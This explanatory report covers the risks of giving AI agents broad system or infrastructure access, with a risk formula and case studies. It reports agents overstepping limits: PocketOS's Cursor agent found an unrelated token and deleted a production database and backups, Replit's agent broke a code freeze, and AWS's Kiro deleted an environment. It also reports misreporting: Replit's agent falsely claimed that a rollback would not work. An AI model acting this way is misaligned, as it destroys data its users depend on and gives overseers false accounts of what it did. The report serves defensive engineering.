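# AI systems in control of critical infrastructure or with full system access: the risks and the proposed limits

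## What it means to give an AI system control, and why the amount of access matters

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, with little or no human input between steps. Companies use agents to write and install software, answer customers and maintain servers. Some operators of critical infrastructure (systems whose failure would endanger the public or halt essential services, such as power, water, transport and communications) also let AI systems adjust their equipment. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong sentence, but an agent has often acted on its error before anyone sees it. The harm depends on how often the agent errs and on what it has permission to access or change. An organisation has far more control over those permissions than over the error rate.

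### From text to action

A language model on its own produces only text. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published in April 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts: the model; a harness of instructions and guardrails around it; tools, such as an email account or expense software; and an environment, meaning the computer, files and networks the agent can reach.

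The model, harness and tools work in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool. The harness checks the request against any rules it has and passes it on. The tool carries out the request, and the harness returns the result to the model, which writes the next request. In Anthropic's example, an agent filing receipts from a business trip reads each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, and submits the claim. When the expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly cap, the agent asks whether it may fetch the company's policy before trying again.

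Most tools also need a credential, such as a password, key or token, that identifies whoever is making the request. The system receiving the request checks the credential but not the reasoning behind the request. An agent with an administrator's token can therefore do whatever the administrator can for as long as it holds the token. Full system access means permission to read, change, delete and run anything that the owner of a computer or account could. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six security agencies from five countries wrote together in 2026, warns that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

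### The steps of delegation

Take a company server that is running out of disk space. Its owner can hand the problem to an AI system in four ways.

1. Advising: the AI system lists the files it would delete, and an engineer deletes them or doesn't.
2. Acting after approval: the AI system prepares the delete command and runs it once the engineer confirms.
3. Acting alone within limits: the AI system deletes files whenever space runs short, but its account works only in the folder for temporary files.
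4. Acting alone with full access: the AI system holds the administrator's account and can delete anything on the machine.

Scales like this are older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts, and the car industry has its own levels for self-driving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer, who can only watch and press an off-switch. It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the model's ability and the tools it has. An agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised, while one with full access to a computer may have to ask before every step. In the disk-space server example, steps 3 and 4 both involve no supervision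 and differ only in access.

People tend to give an agent more control as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still watching it. They had moved from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something went wrong, which works as long as someone can still undo the action.

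### When the action moves equipment

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and breakers. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, compares it with office computing. In a plant, the top priority is human safety, rather than the protection of data as in an office. Engineers can reboot a malfunctioning office computer with little risk from the brief downtime, but many plant processes run continuously and engineers plan outages days or weeks ahead, so a reboot may not be acceptable.

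Restarting a controller restores its software but doesn't repair physical damage, such as a pipe that burst because a wrong command shut a valve. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) contrasts a failed model at a bank, which may cause a needless fraud alert, with one at a water utility, which may leave the pipes dry.

OT can also lack protections that are standard in an office. Equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, NIST notes, and many systems may have no encryption, error logs or passwords. Hazardous plants do have safety functions, which are equipment or software meant to prevent injury or damage when the normal controls fail. A typical one has its own sensors and logic, and brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a set threshold. Engineers traditionally kept these safety systems physically separate from the ordinary controls, but some newer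 designs let the two communicate. Anyone installing an AI system in a plant needs to know which design the plant has, because the connection may give the AI system access to the safety functions as well.

### The vocabulary of limits

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. Blast radius is everything that one mistaken or hijacked action could damage. In a house with separate circuits, for example, a faulty toaster cuts power only to the kitchen instead of the whole house. Human approval means that a person must confirm an action before the AI system carries it out. A fallback is the conventional automation or manual operation that takes over when the AI system is off or has failed.

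An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo in time to prevent harm. Some actions are harder to undo than others, and *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, gives rough scores for this difficulty: 0 for reading, 0.10 for writing to a file that keeps its old versions, 0.70 for deleting something that can be restored, and 0.80 for sending an email. These scores are starting judgements, and a deployer (the organisation that puts the AI system to use) should adjust them to fit its own backups and approvals.

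Irreversible actions seem to be rare, though even a small share adds up over many actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface, or 80 in every 10,000, were irreversible, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Claude classified the actions, and nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where actions are comparatively easy to undo.

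### Where failures come from

- The agent makes a plain mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent with the task of asking a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. The task never called for renaming accounts, but the agent's administrator login allowed it.
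- The agent misreads an instruction. A manager who asks it to clear out old customer records may mean "archive them", and the agent deletes them.
- Somebody attacks the agent, by stealing its credentials or by prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the agent reads.
- The agent pursues the wrong goal. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates, because updates mean reboots.
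- The failure spreads between systems, as when one agent invents a result and the agents downstream accept it as true.

### A simple risk model

Four quantities give a rough estimate of what an agent may cost its owner:

expected loss = number of actions × chance that an action is harmful × share not caught in time × damage within reach

Versions of this formula appear in several places. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, adapts the formula banks use for bad loans. It replaces the chance of default with the chance of a harmful action, the loss given default with the action's severity, and the sum exposed with the action's blast radius.

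Suppose each action an agent takes has a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, and the errors are independent. Over 10,000 actions, the chance of no harmful actions is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. That chance is just under 10% over 1,000 actions and above 99.99% over 100,000. A fault too rare to show up in a few hundred test actions can therefore be almost certain to occur during a year of service.

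Suppose also that checks catch nine in ten harmful actions, and that each one they miss does $1 million of damage. The expected loss is 10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 × $1,000,000, or $100,000. But the owner has roughly a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing, so a firm that could not survive a $1 million loss should not be reassured by the average.

| Term | Limits that reduce it | Change in the example | New expected loss |
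|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | Rate limits, fewer delegated tasks | 10,000 to 2,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of a harmful action | Better models, clearer instructions, testing, defences against attack | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 | $50,000 |
| Share not caught in time | Human approval, automatic checks, monitoring, a delay before deletion takes effect | 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 | $50,000 |
| Damage within reach | Least privilege, isolation, separate copies of data, fallback, safety functions | $1,000,000 to $10,000 | $1,000 |

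The numbers are invented, but the large figure in the last row reflects a real difference. Removing one credential can reduce the possible damage a hundredfold in an afternoon, while no setting can reduce a model's error rate that much so quickly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also argues that an organisation can cut expected harm substantially without changing the failure rate, by narrowing what the agent has authority to do.

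An irreversible action is caught in time only if it is caught before it happens. Nagaraj and Lee prove that nothing substitutes for prevention against irreversible harm, but their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the action. When an approver can stop the action, approval is a form of prevention.

### Where the independence assumption fails

The 63% figure holds only if errors are independent, but the expected loss is the same either way because averages add up regardless. *CASEL* (2026), a method for making agents weigh consequences before they act, relies on this to keep a running total of risk. If harmful actions came in bursts of ten with the same overall average, only about one in ten runs of 10,000 actions would contain any, but each of those runs would contain at least ten.

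There is decent evidence that errors come in bursts. Wang and colleagues cite results for a coding agent built on the older model GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks may cause both failures, which would explain part of the gap. In a cleaner experiment, wrong answers were planted in a model's record of its earlier steps, and the model's later accuracy fell. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption, and concludes that long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong.

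The length of a job also matters. In four experiments on an artificial task, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that two models did worse on the same early steps when asked for twice as many steps in total. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read. Still, an error rate measured in short trials may be too low for long jobs. Researchers have not settled whether the rate rises or falls as a job goes on. Ord proposed a constant failure rate in 2025 but concluded in 2026 that the rate probably falls, and Zhao shows that the question cannot be settled from the usual curves of success against task length.

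Using several AI agents gives less protection than it seems to, because they can fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 AI-written versions of one program on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their faults were independent. Human programmers showed the same pattern in 1986. Majority voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so redundancy helps, but less than it would with independent faults. Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models had more closely matched errors.

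Checks have the same weakness. Two checks that each miss one harmful action in ten will together miss one in 100 if their misses are unrelated, but may miss nearly one in ten if both rely on the same false log entry. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A Claude model annotated the runs, and because the sample included only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch their errors. Human reviewers are not a reliable fix either. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, and Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and rubber-stamp requests. An attacker does not have to rely on chance, because an input that produces the harmful action can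 be used again.

### Why operators delegate

The programmable controllers that NIST describes have long run equipment with minimal human involvement, partly because some processes need a response faster than a person can give one. AI agents extend this automation to work that nobody could write fixed rules for. An agent that watches a system all night may cost an operator less than another shift, cover a post that the operator cannot fill, or save an engineer a trip to a remote site.

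People also make mistakes, and a fair comparison applies the same formula to them. An engineer who makes one harmful mistake in 1,000 actions is ten times as dangerous per action as the agent in the example, if both have the same access and the same checks. Feng and colleagues point out that human involvement can make results worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, but they fit the general experience that an agent can be given more autonomy as it proves reliable.

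Delegation also changes the other terms. An agent that is ten times as reliable as the engineer but takes ten times as many actions still does the same number of harmful things. It also does them faster, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. An engineer deleting the wrong folders by hand may notice the mistake at the second folder, but by then an agent would have deleted every folder on the list.

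## PocketOS: a coding agent deletes a company's database and backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live production database, which those firms depended on, and every recent backup the company could see, in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a hosting company, stored the data. PocketOS's founder and Railway have each published an account, and they agree on which command deleted the data but not on all the causes of the deletion.

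### The deletion

The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X the next day, describes these steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes before customers see them.
2. It hit a credential mismatch, so it could not go on with the login details it had.
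3. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is Railway's unit of storage, roughly the disk a database lives on. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. It searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
5. It sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to operate the service. The request held the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID.
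6. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once.

The volume held the production data. The request gave only an ID, with no mention of staging or production, so nothing in it would have exposed the mistake if the agent had the wrong environment in mind. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the command and explains that the API treated it like any other request with a valid token.

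ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time, though his post doesn't mention this. Monitoring would hardly have helped, because a single request deleted the database and the backups. Experienced users of coding agents tend to step in when something goes wrong, but that requires time between the first sign of trouble and the harm.

### What PocketOS lost and what it got back

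The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, and on Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had joined in those three months had no accounts in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer.

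Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced on Sunday 26 April that the data had been recovered, and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this happened 30 minutes after the two men connected. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows the announcement with Monday's date, perhaps because of a time difference.

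Several reports cover events only up to Saturday. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* puts the loss at three months of data. Both match Crane's first post, but the 30 hours were the time from the deletion to his writing. Customers were by then working from the old backup, and the full recovery was still to come. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS is back "with all their data", but doesn't give the age of the copy. An account in the AI Incident Database says only that Railway recovered "a more recent backup", so a little data from just before the deletion could be missing. The permanent loss was therefore small or nil, and the main harm was about two days of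 disruption.

Accounts differ on what happened to the backups. Crane says Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, so they were lost with it. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion cascaded and made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" in case of fire, flood or hardware failure. Either way, Crane had no recent backup that he could restore himself.

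Customers also had little reason to count on the off-site copies. On 14 April, ten days before the deletion, a user asked Railway for any snapshot of three months of lost data (mihaelgirotto01-ai, 2026, *Volume accidentally overwritten*). Railway's support bot replied that the company had none beyond the backups customers set up themselves. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views within days, and a customer with a smaller audience might have waited longer for the chief executive to respond.

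### Would removing one failure have been enough?

Several things had to go wrong together for the database to be deleted and its backups apparently lost. The table shows what would have happened without each failure if everything else had stayed the same.

| Failure | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume | It reports the mismatch and waits | No deletion that day, but the token still lies in the file |
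| The agent could read the token | Crane keeps the token out of its reach | No deletion, unless the agent finds another token |
| The token covered the whole account | It works only for managing domains | No deletion |
| The token covered the whole account | It works in only one environment | No deletion if that is staging; the same deletion if it is production |
| Railway asked for no confirmation | The API asks for the volume's name | Probably the same deletion, because the agent can supply the name |
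| Railway asked for no confirmation | A person must confirm by phone or email | No deletion, if the person reads the request properly |
| The deletion took effect at once | Railway waits 48 hours before erasing | The database goes offline, but PocketOS can restore it |
| Recent backups disappeared with the volume | PocketOS has a recent copy elsewhere | An outage, and the loss of changes made since that copy |

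Most of these changes would have been enough on their own, but the details matter. For example, Crane complains that Railway's API had no "type DELETE to confirm" step, but an agent can type DELETE. He seems to recognize this, because his list of demands includes a confirmation that an agent cannot complete.

The two accounts conflict on whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. At least one customer, pascal, had asked about restricted keys on Railway's forum more than a year before the incident. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed and that Crane's had account-wide access, though he concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway listed three types in its August 2026 documentation: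 one for everything in an account, one for a single workspace, and one for a single environment within a project.

Both are partly right. Railway's token types limit where a token works, but Crane needed a limit on what the token could do. Web domains usually point to a live service, so a token for managing PocketOS's domains may well have needed access to production. In that case, even Railway's narrowest type might have allowed the deletion, but a token that could only change domains would have prevented it.

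The failure PocketOS could most easily have fixed by itself was where it stored its backups. Railway was already warning in February 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane calls the warning "buried", which is fair, since it was one line in a list of caveats. But a backup stored with another company would have limited his loss to a day or so of bookings, whatever Railway's API did.

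### Instructions and enforced limits

PocketOS had told the agent not to take this kind of action. Crane reports that Cursor's built-in instructions and his own project rules both applied. One rule forbade destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Another, which included an expletive, forbade the agent from ever guessing.

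Crane describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing." An instruction is text that the model reads along with the rest of its input. It makes some actions less likely, but a request that breaks the instruction still goes through unless a separate check stops it. An enforced limit works outside the model, for instance in the token's permissions or in the API that receives the request, and blocks the action whatever the model writes.

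The git rule was also worded too narrowly, because the agent deleted the volume with a web request, not a git command. A careful engineer would have understood that a rule against wiping code also covers wiping the company's data, but a rule worded this way relies on the reader to infer that.

Enforced limits can have gaps too. In August 2025, Railway began letting customers restore a deleted volume within 48 hours (Railway, 2025). An apparent staff reply to sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, explains that this grace period covered deletions through the dashboard but not through the API command that the agent used. Still, an engineer could have found that gap with one test on an empty volume. Tests of an instruction are less reliable, because a model's response depends on everything else it has read, so it may follow the instruction in a hundred tests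 and break it in the next.

Cursor does advertise something closer to an enforced limit. Its documentation, which Crane quotes, describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production systems. It is unclear why they didn't stop this one, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. One possible reason is that the command was a general-purpose web request with the deletion inside its text, which a filter looking for dangerous commands could miss. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent kept running commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in how Cursor enforces its Plan Mode, which should keep the agent from changing anything before the user approves.

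### The "confession"

Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record", and most headlines led with it.

The agent's apology is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The model wrote the apology after the deletion, in answer to a question that assumed wrongdoing, when it could already see the rules and the result. Such a question would probably lead the model to apologize and list the broken rules, whatever had caused the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point and adds that studies have found AI agents telling users what will please them.

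Other evidence supports some of the reply. Crane confirms that the rules match Cursor's published wording and his own project's, and nobody disputes that the agent acted without being asked. The guess about staging is plausible because the agent was working there, but the reply can't confirm it. A log of what the agent read and wrote before the deletion request would be much better evidence, because it would show whether the agent had looked up which environment the volume belonged to.

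Nine months earlier, after a similar deletion, an agent had made a false statement about something more important than its motives.

### The Replit and DataTalks.Club deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds and runs apps from plain-language requests. Nine days in, the agent deleted his production database, although Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which bars any change to the live system. The database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, by SaaStr's count. According to Fortune, the agent said it had "panicked" when it saw empty query results, and it told Lemkin that a rollback would not work.

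The rollback did work, and Lemkin got his data back. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback covers database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could restore. He told Fortune that next time he would challenge a claim like that.

The freeze failed for the same reason as Crane's rules. It was only an instruction, and the agent kept its access to the database. Suspending the agent's write access would have enforced the freeze.

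SaaStr names the mixing of development and production data as the biggest problem. The agent worked directly on the live database during development, so any mistake it made while building the app was made in production. PocketOS, by contrast, had a separate staging environment but didn't keep the credentials separate. A test environment contains an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't find anything there that gives it access to production, such as a forgotten token in a file.

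In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs a platform for managing courses. HotHardware reports that the deletion removed 2.5 years of records. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* explains that the agent had mistakenly created duplicates, and deleted the database after trying to clean them up. The developer, Grigorev, was hosting the data on Amazon Web Services. He paid for a higher level of support, and Amazon restored the data within 24 hours. An AI tool acting with an engineer's permissions was also involved in an outage at Amazon itself.

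In all three cases, the data was recovered because a usable copy survived. The agent's instructions and explanations did not help in any of them.

### What the companies changed

Railway closed the route that the agent had used. Its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volume deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups, and promises clearer choices when customers create tokens. In November, Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announced that administrators could see and revoke every token in their workspace. Until then, only a workspace token's creator could see or revoke it.

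These changes cover less than the publicity may have led customers to expect. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a production volume, and was told that the grace period applies to deleting a volume, not wiping it. Another customer, docrocket-mad, described in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* how a command inside the database had erased a business's bookings and financial records. He asked for the kind of recovery that PocketOS had received, but was told that Railway's safeguards apply when somebody deletes the volume itself, and that his volume was intact although its data was gone.

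Railway has changed where it stores backups less than it suggested it would. Days after the incident, an apparent staff member said in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* that Railway was separating backups from volumes. But in October 2026, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and advised customers to keep a copy off-site.

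Replit went further by taking the production database out of the agent's ordinary workspace. Within days, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development and production databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation was being tested and would reach all users within weeks. Replit now gives the published app a production database while the editor keeps using a development one. The two have run on different infrastructure since December 2025, according to Replit's documentation.

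Grigorev left the agent unchanged but added backups in more places, daily tests of whether they can be restored, and deletion protection, a setting that makes the hosting service refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the setting off.

### Were these ordinary engineering failures?

Many engineers thought the AI was irrelevant. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software blunders, mocked both the token's unlimited permissions and the decision to store it with the code. One commenter in sungkhum's thread told customers they would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in a random file.

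Good evidence supports this view. Some months before the incident, in the Railway forum post *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny wrote that he often wiped test volumes by hand and feared he would one day wipe production and find the backups gone too. PocketOS had the same kind of accident, but an agent caused it. The customers who overwrote or replaced their volumes described their accidents without mentioning an agent. The fixes that Railway, Replit and Grigorev made would protect a company from a tired employee's mistakes just as well as from an agent's.

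The view explains the size of the damage better than what triggered it. The token had sat in its file without causing harm. A deployment script would never have picked it up, because a script only uses the credentials its author gave it. An employee who found it would probably have wondered what it was for before using it to delete a disk. The agent searched for a way past an obstacle, found the token and used it for a purpose Crane never intended. An API without an undo was tolerable while its callers were mostly scripts that did the same thing every time. Abdelwahab concedes that agents are stretching the assumptions behind Railway's API, and notes that agents often fail to tell staging from production.

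The old engineering faults determined how much damage was possible, and the agent raised the chance that something would trigger them. It is unknown by how much, because nobody has counted how often people and agents delete production data for the same amount of work. News coverage is a poor guide, since a deletion by an AI agent is far more likely to be reported than one by a person.

The engineers' view also leaves open who should have fixed the faults. When a critic accused Crane of blaming everyone except PocketOS, Crane compared himself to someone who had paid for airbags that failed. That is a reasonable complaint about Railway's lack of an undo and Cursor's advertised guardrails. It is weaker for the backups, because Railway had published the warning and Crane could have kept a second copy himself.

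Crane also stresses that he was using the best model on sale, so a vendor could not tell him to buy a better one. Newer models have not ended such accidents. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 the later Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that in September a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

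## Amazon Web Services: an AI tool acts with an engineer's permissions

In December 2025, an AI tool at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, was working with the permissions of the engineer using it. Unlike PocketOS's agent, which had to find a token before it could delete anything, the tool already had the access it needed. One AWS service then went down for a reported 13 hours. Amazon and the employees who described the event to the press agree on much of what happened, but Amazon calls it user error and denies that AI was the cause.

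### The interruption

The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published on 20 February 2026, cites four people familiar with the matter. They said the interruption came in mid-December, after engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes. Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025, uses internally and sells to customers. It reportedly concluded that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

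Neither Amazon nor the newspaper has published the task that the engineers gave Kiro. A senior AWS employee said only that the engineers let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". Amazon has not released its internal postmortem, which may contain the instruction and the commands.

Deleting and recreating is a normal way to repair a cloud system. Engineers describe the servers and settings in a file, and a program such as AWS's CloudFormation builds the system from that file, so they can delete a broken copy and build a new one. This is often the quickest fix in a test environment, but in production, customers may lose the service until the rebuild finishes. Quinn (2026) writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Kiro ran a CloudFormation teardown, but he doesn't name a source for that detail.

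Amazon also disputes the scale of the interruption. In a rebuttal published the same day as the newspaper's report, it calls the interruption an "extremely limited event" in one of AWS's 39 regions (geographic groups of data centres). It says computing, storage and databases kept working and no customer inquired about the interruption. Quinn, a consultant who helps companies cut their AWS bills, objects that Cost Explorer went down for AWS's whole mainland China partition, which runs separately from the rest of AWS. Both could be right if one region provides Cost Explorer for all of mainland China. Either way, the harm was small, far less than that of the 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which took ChatGPT and many other services offline.

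### How Kiro got the engineer's permissions

AWS employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. In outline, the arrangement works like this:

1. An engineer signs in under a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.
2. The engineer starts Kiro, which sends its requests with that role's credentials.
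3. AWS carries out any request that the role allows, including a deletion, as if the engineer had typed it.

Three controls might have prevented the deletion, including tighter permissions on the engineer's role. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". A narrower role would have blocked both the engineer and Kiro.

Kiro also has its own control. By default, it requests authorisation before taking any action, but the request goes to the same person who delegated the job. Users can configure which actions Kiro may take, and Amazon has not said whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned the request off.

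The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people to push changes, but here it had its operator's permissions. The usual sign-off would have involved someone besides the engineer. The published accounts don't explain exactly how the operator's permissions removed the requirement. Most likely, sign-off was part of the normal release process, and the engineer's broad role allowed direct changes to production, which Kiro could then make too. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access, which fits this explanation.

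### Whose error was it?

Amazon told the Financial Times that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved" and that any developer tool or manual action could cause the same issue. The newspaper's sources said it was the second such disruption in a few months, and the senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. In both, an engineer had too much access and an agent was using it. The senior employee's complaint was partly about the engineers, who had left the agent to work alone. Amazon's account is weakest in its use of the word "coincidence", which implies that the AI made no difference. If Kiro did choose to delete the environment, a different choice would have left the service running, even with such broad access. Amazon hasn't addressed that choice in its published statements.

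The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that adding safeguards afterwards is hard to reconcile with a finding of user error. That objection is weak, since a second reviewer catches people's mistakes too. But "user error" leaves out whoever designed a system in which one wrong access role could bring down a service. Amazon nearly conceded this about a later outage on its shopping site, writing that its systems had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have".

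Both sides also had interests in the dispute. Amazon sells Kiro. Some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work, and the company was tracking whether 80% of its developers used them for coding every week.

### Could a person have done the same?

Amazon's claim is correct about permissions, since anyone with that role could have deleted the environment. But permissions determine only one term in the expected-loss formula, the damage within reach. A person and an agent with the same role can still differ in how many actions they take, how often an action is harmful and how often somebody catches it in time.

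A group of AI agents can take far more actions than an engineer with the same permissions, which makes an accidental deletion more likely even if each action is equally risky. Suppose a role stays too broad for 100 days, and one in 100,000 actions taken under it would delete a live resource. If errors are independent, an engineer who takes 20 actions a day has about a 2% chance of causing a deletion in that time, while a group of agents that takes 2,000 actions a day has about an 86% chance.

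*How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that thousands of Amazon's agents wrote every line of AWS Emulator, a local emulator of AWS. Those agents wrote code and did not run live systems, but another Amazon team uses agents to investigate production faults. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a shared tracker that the team uses so that ten agents looking at the same incident file one escalation instead of ten. Without it, each agent could reasonably decide to escalate, and together they would flood another team with duplicates.

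An agent's speed also leaves less time to catch a mistake, as happened at PocketOS. Nobody has published the timing of Kiro's commands, so it is unclear how much speed mattered at AWS. Faster detection would have shortened the interruption only if someone could have stopped the deletion midway.

How much context an agent has affects how often its actions are harmful. Fortune (2026), which quotes Deoras of AWS, explains that agents that reason for too long without checking the real environment form assumptions that no longer match it, then issue commands based on them. An engineer on the Cost Explorer team would know that customers rely on the service and might know how long a rebuild takes. An agent has only its training and what its instructions, files and tools supply. Somarouthu's team provides the missing context through 107 written playbooks and hundreds of stored corrections. A new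 employee would also lack this context, but a careful manager would not let them change production alone.

Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not give the number of incidents per change with and without AI, which would be needed to compare them. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the code-review company CodeRabbit compared 470 proposed changes to open-source software and found about 1.7 times as many issues in those written by AI. CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells a remedy for such issues, and faults in proposed code are different from bad decisions on a live system. A person could have caused the December interruption, but the number of agents and their limited context are good reasons to expect such accidents more often when agents hold the same role.

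### The second incident and the March meeting

Three employees told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer, an earlier AI coding assistant, was involved in the other outage. Their account is the only evidence of its involvement. Amazon replied that this incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but elsewhere within Amazon. Amazon had described both outages as user error. An early Reuters story dated both to December, but the Financial Times had dated only the Kiro outage to that month.

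In March 2026 the argument moved to Amazon's shopping site, after several outages in one week. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for a meeting led by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, and NDTV relay further details from internal documents. The table separates what Amazon has confirmed from what comes only from those reports.

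| Subject | Amazon's statements | Reported from internal documents |
|---|---|---|
| The outages | Several unrelated faults within a week; a faulty software deployment caused one of nearly six hours | A "trend of incidents" over several months, with a "high blast radius" |
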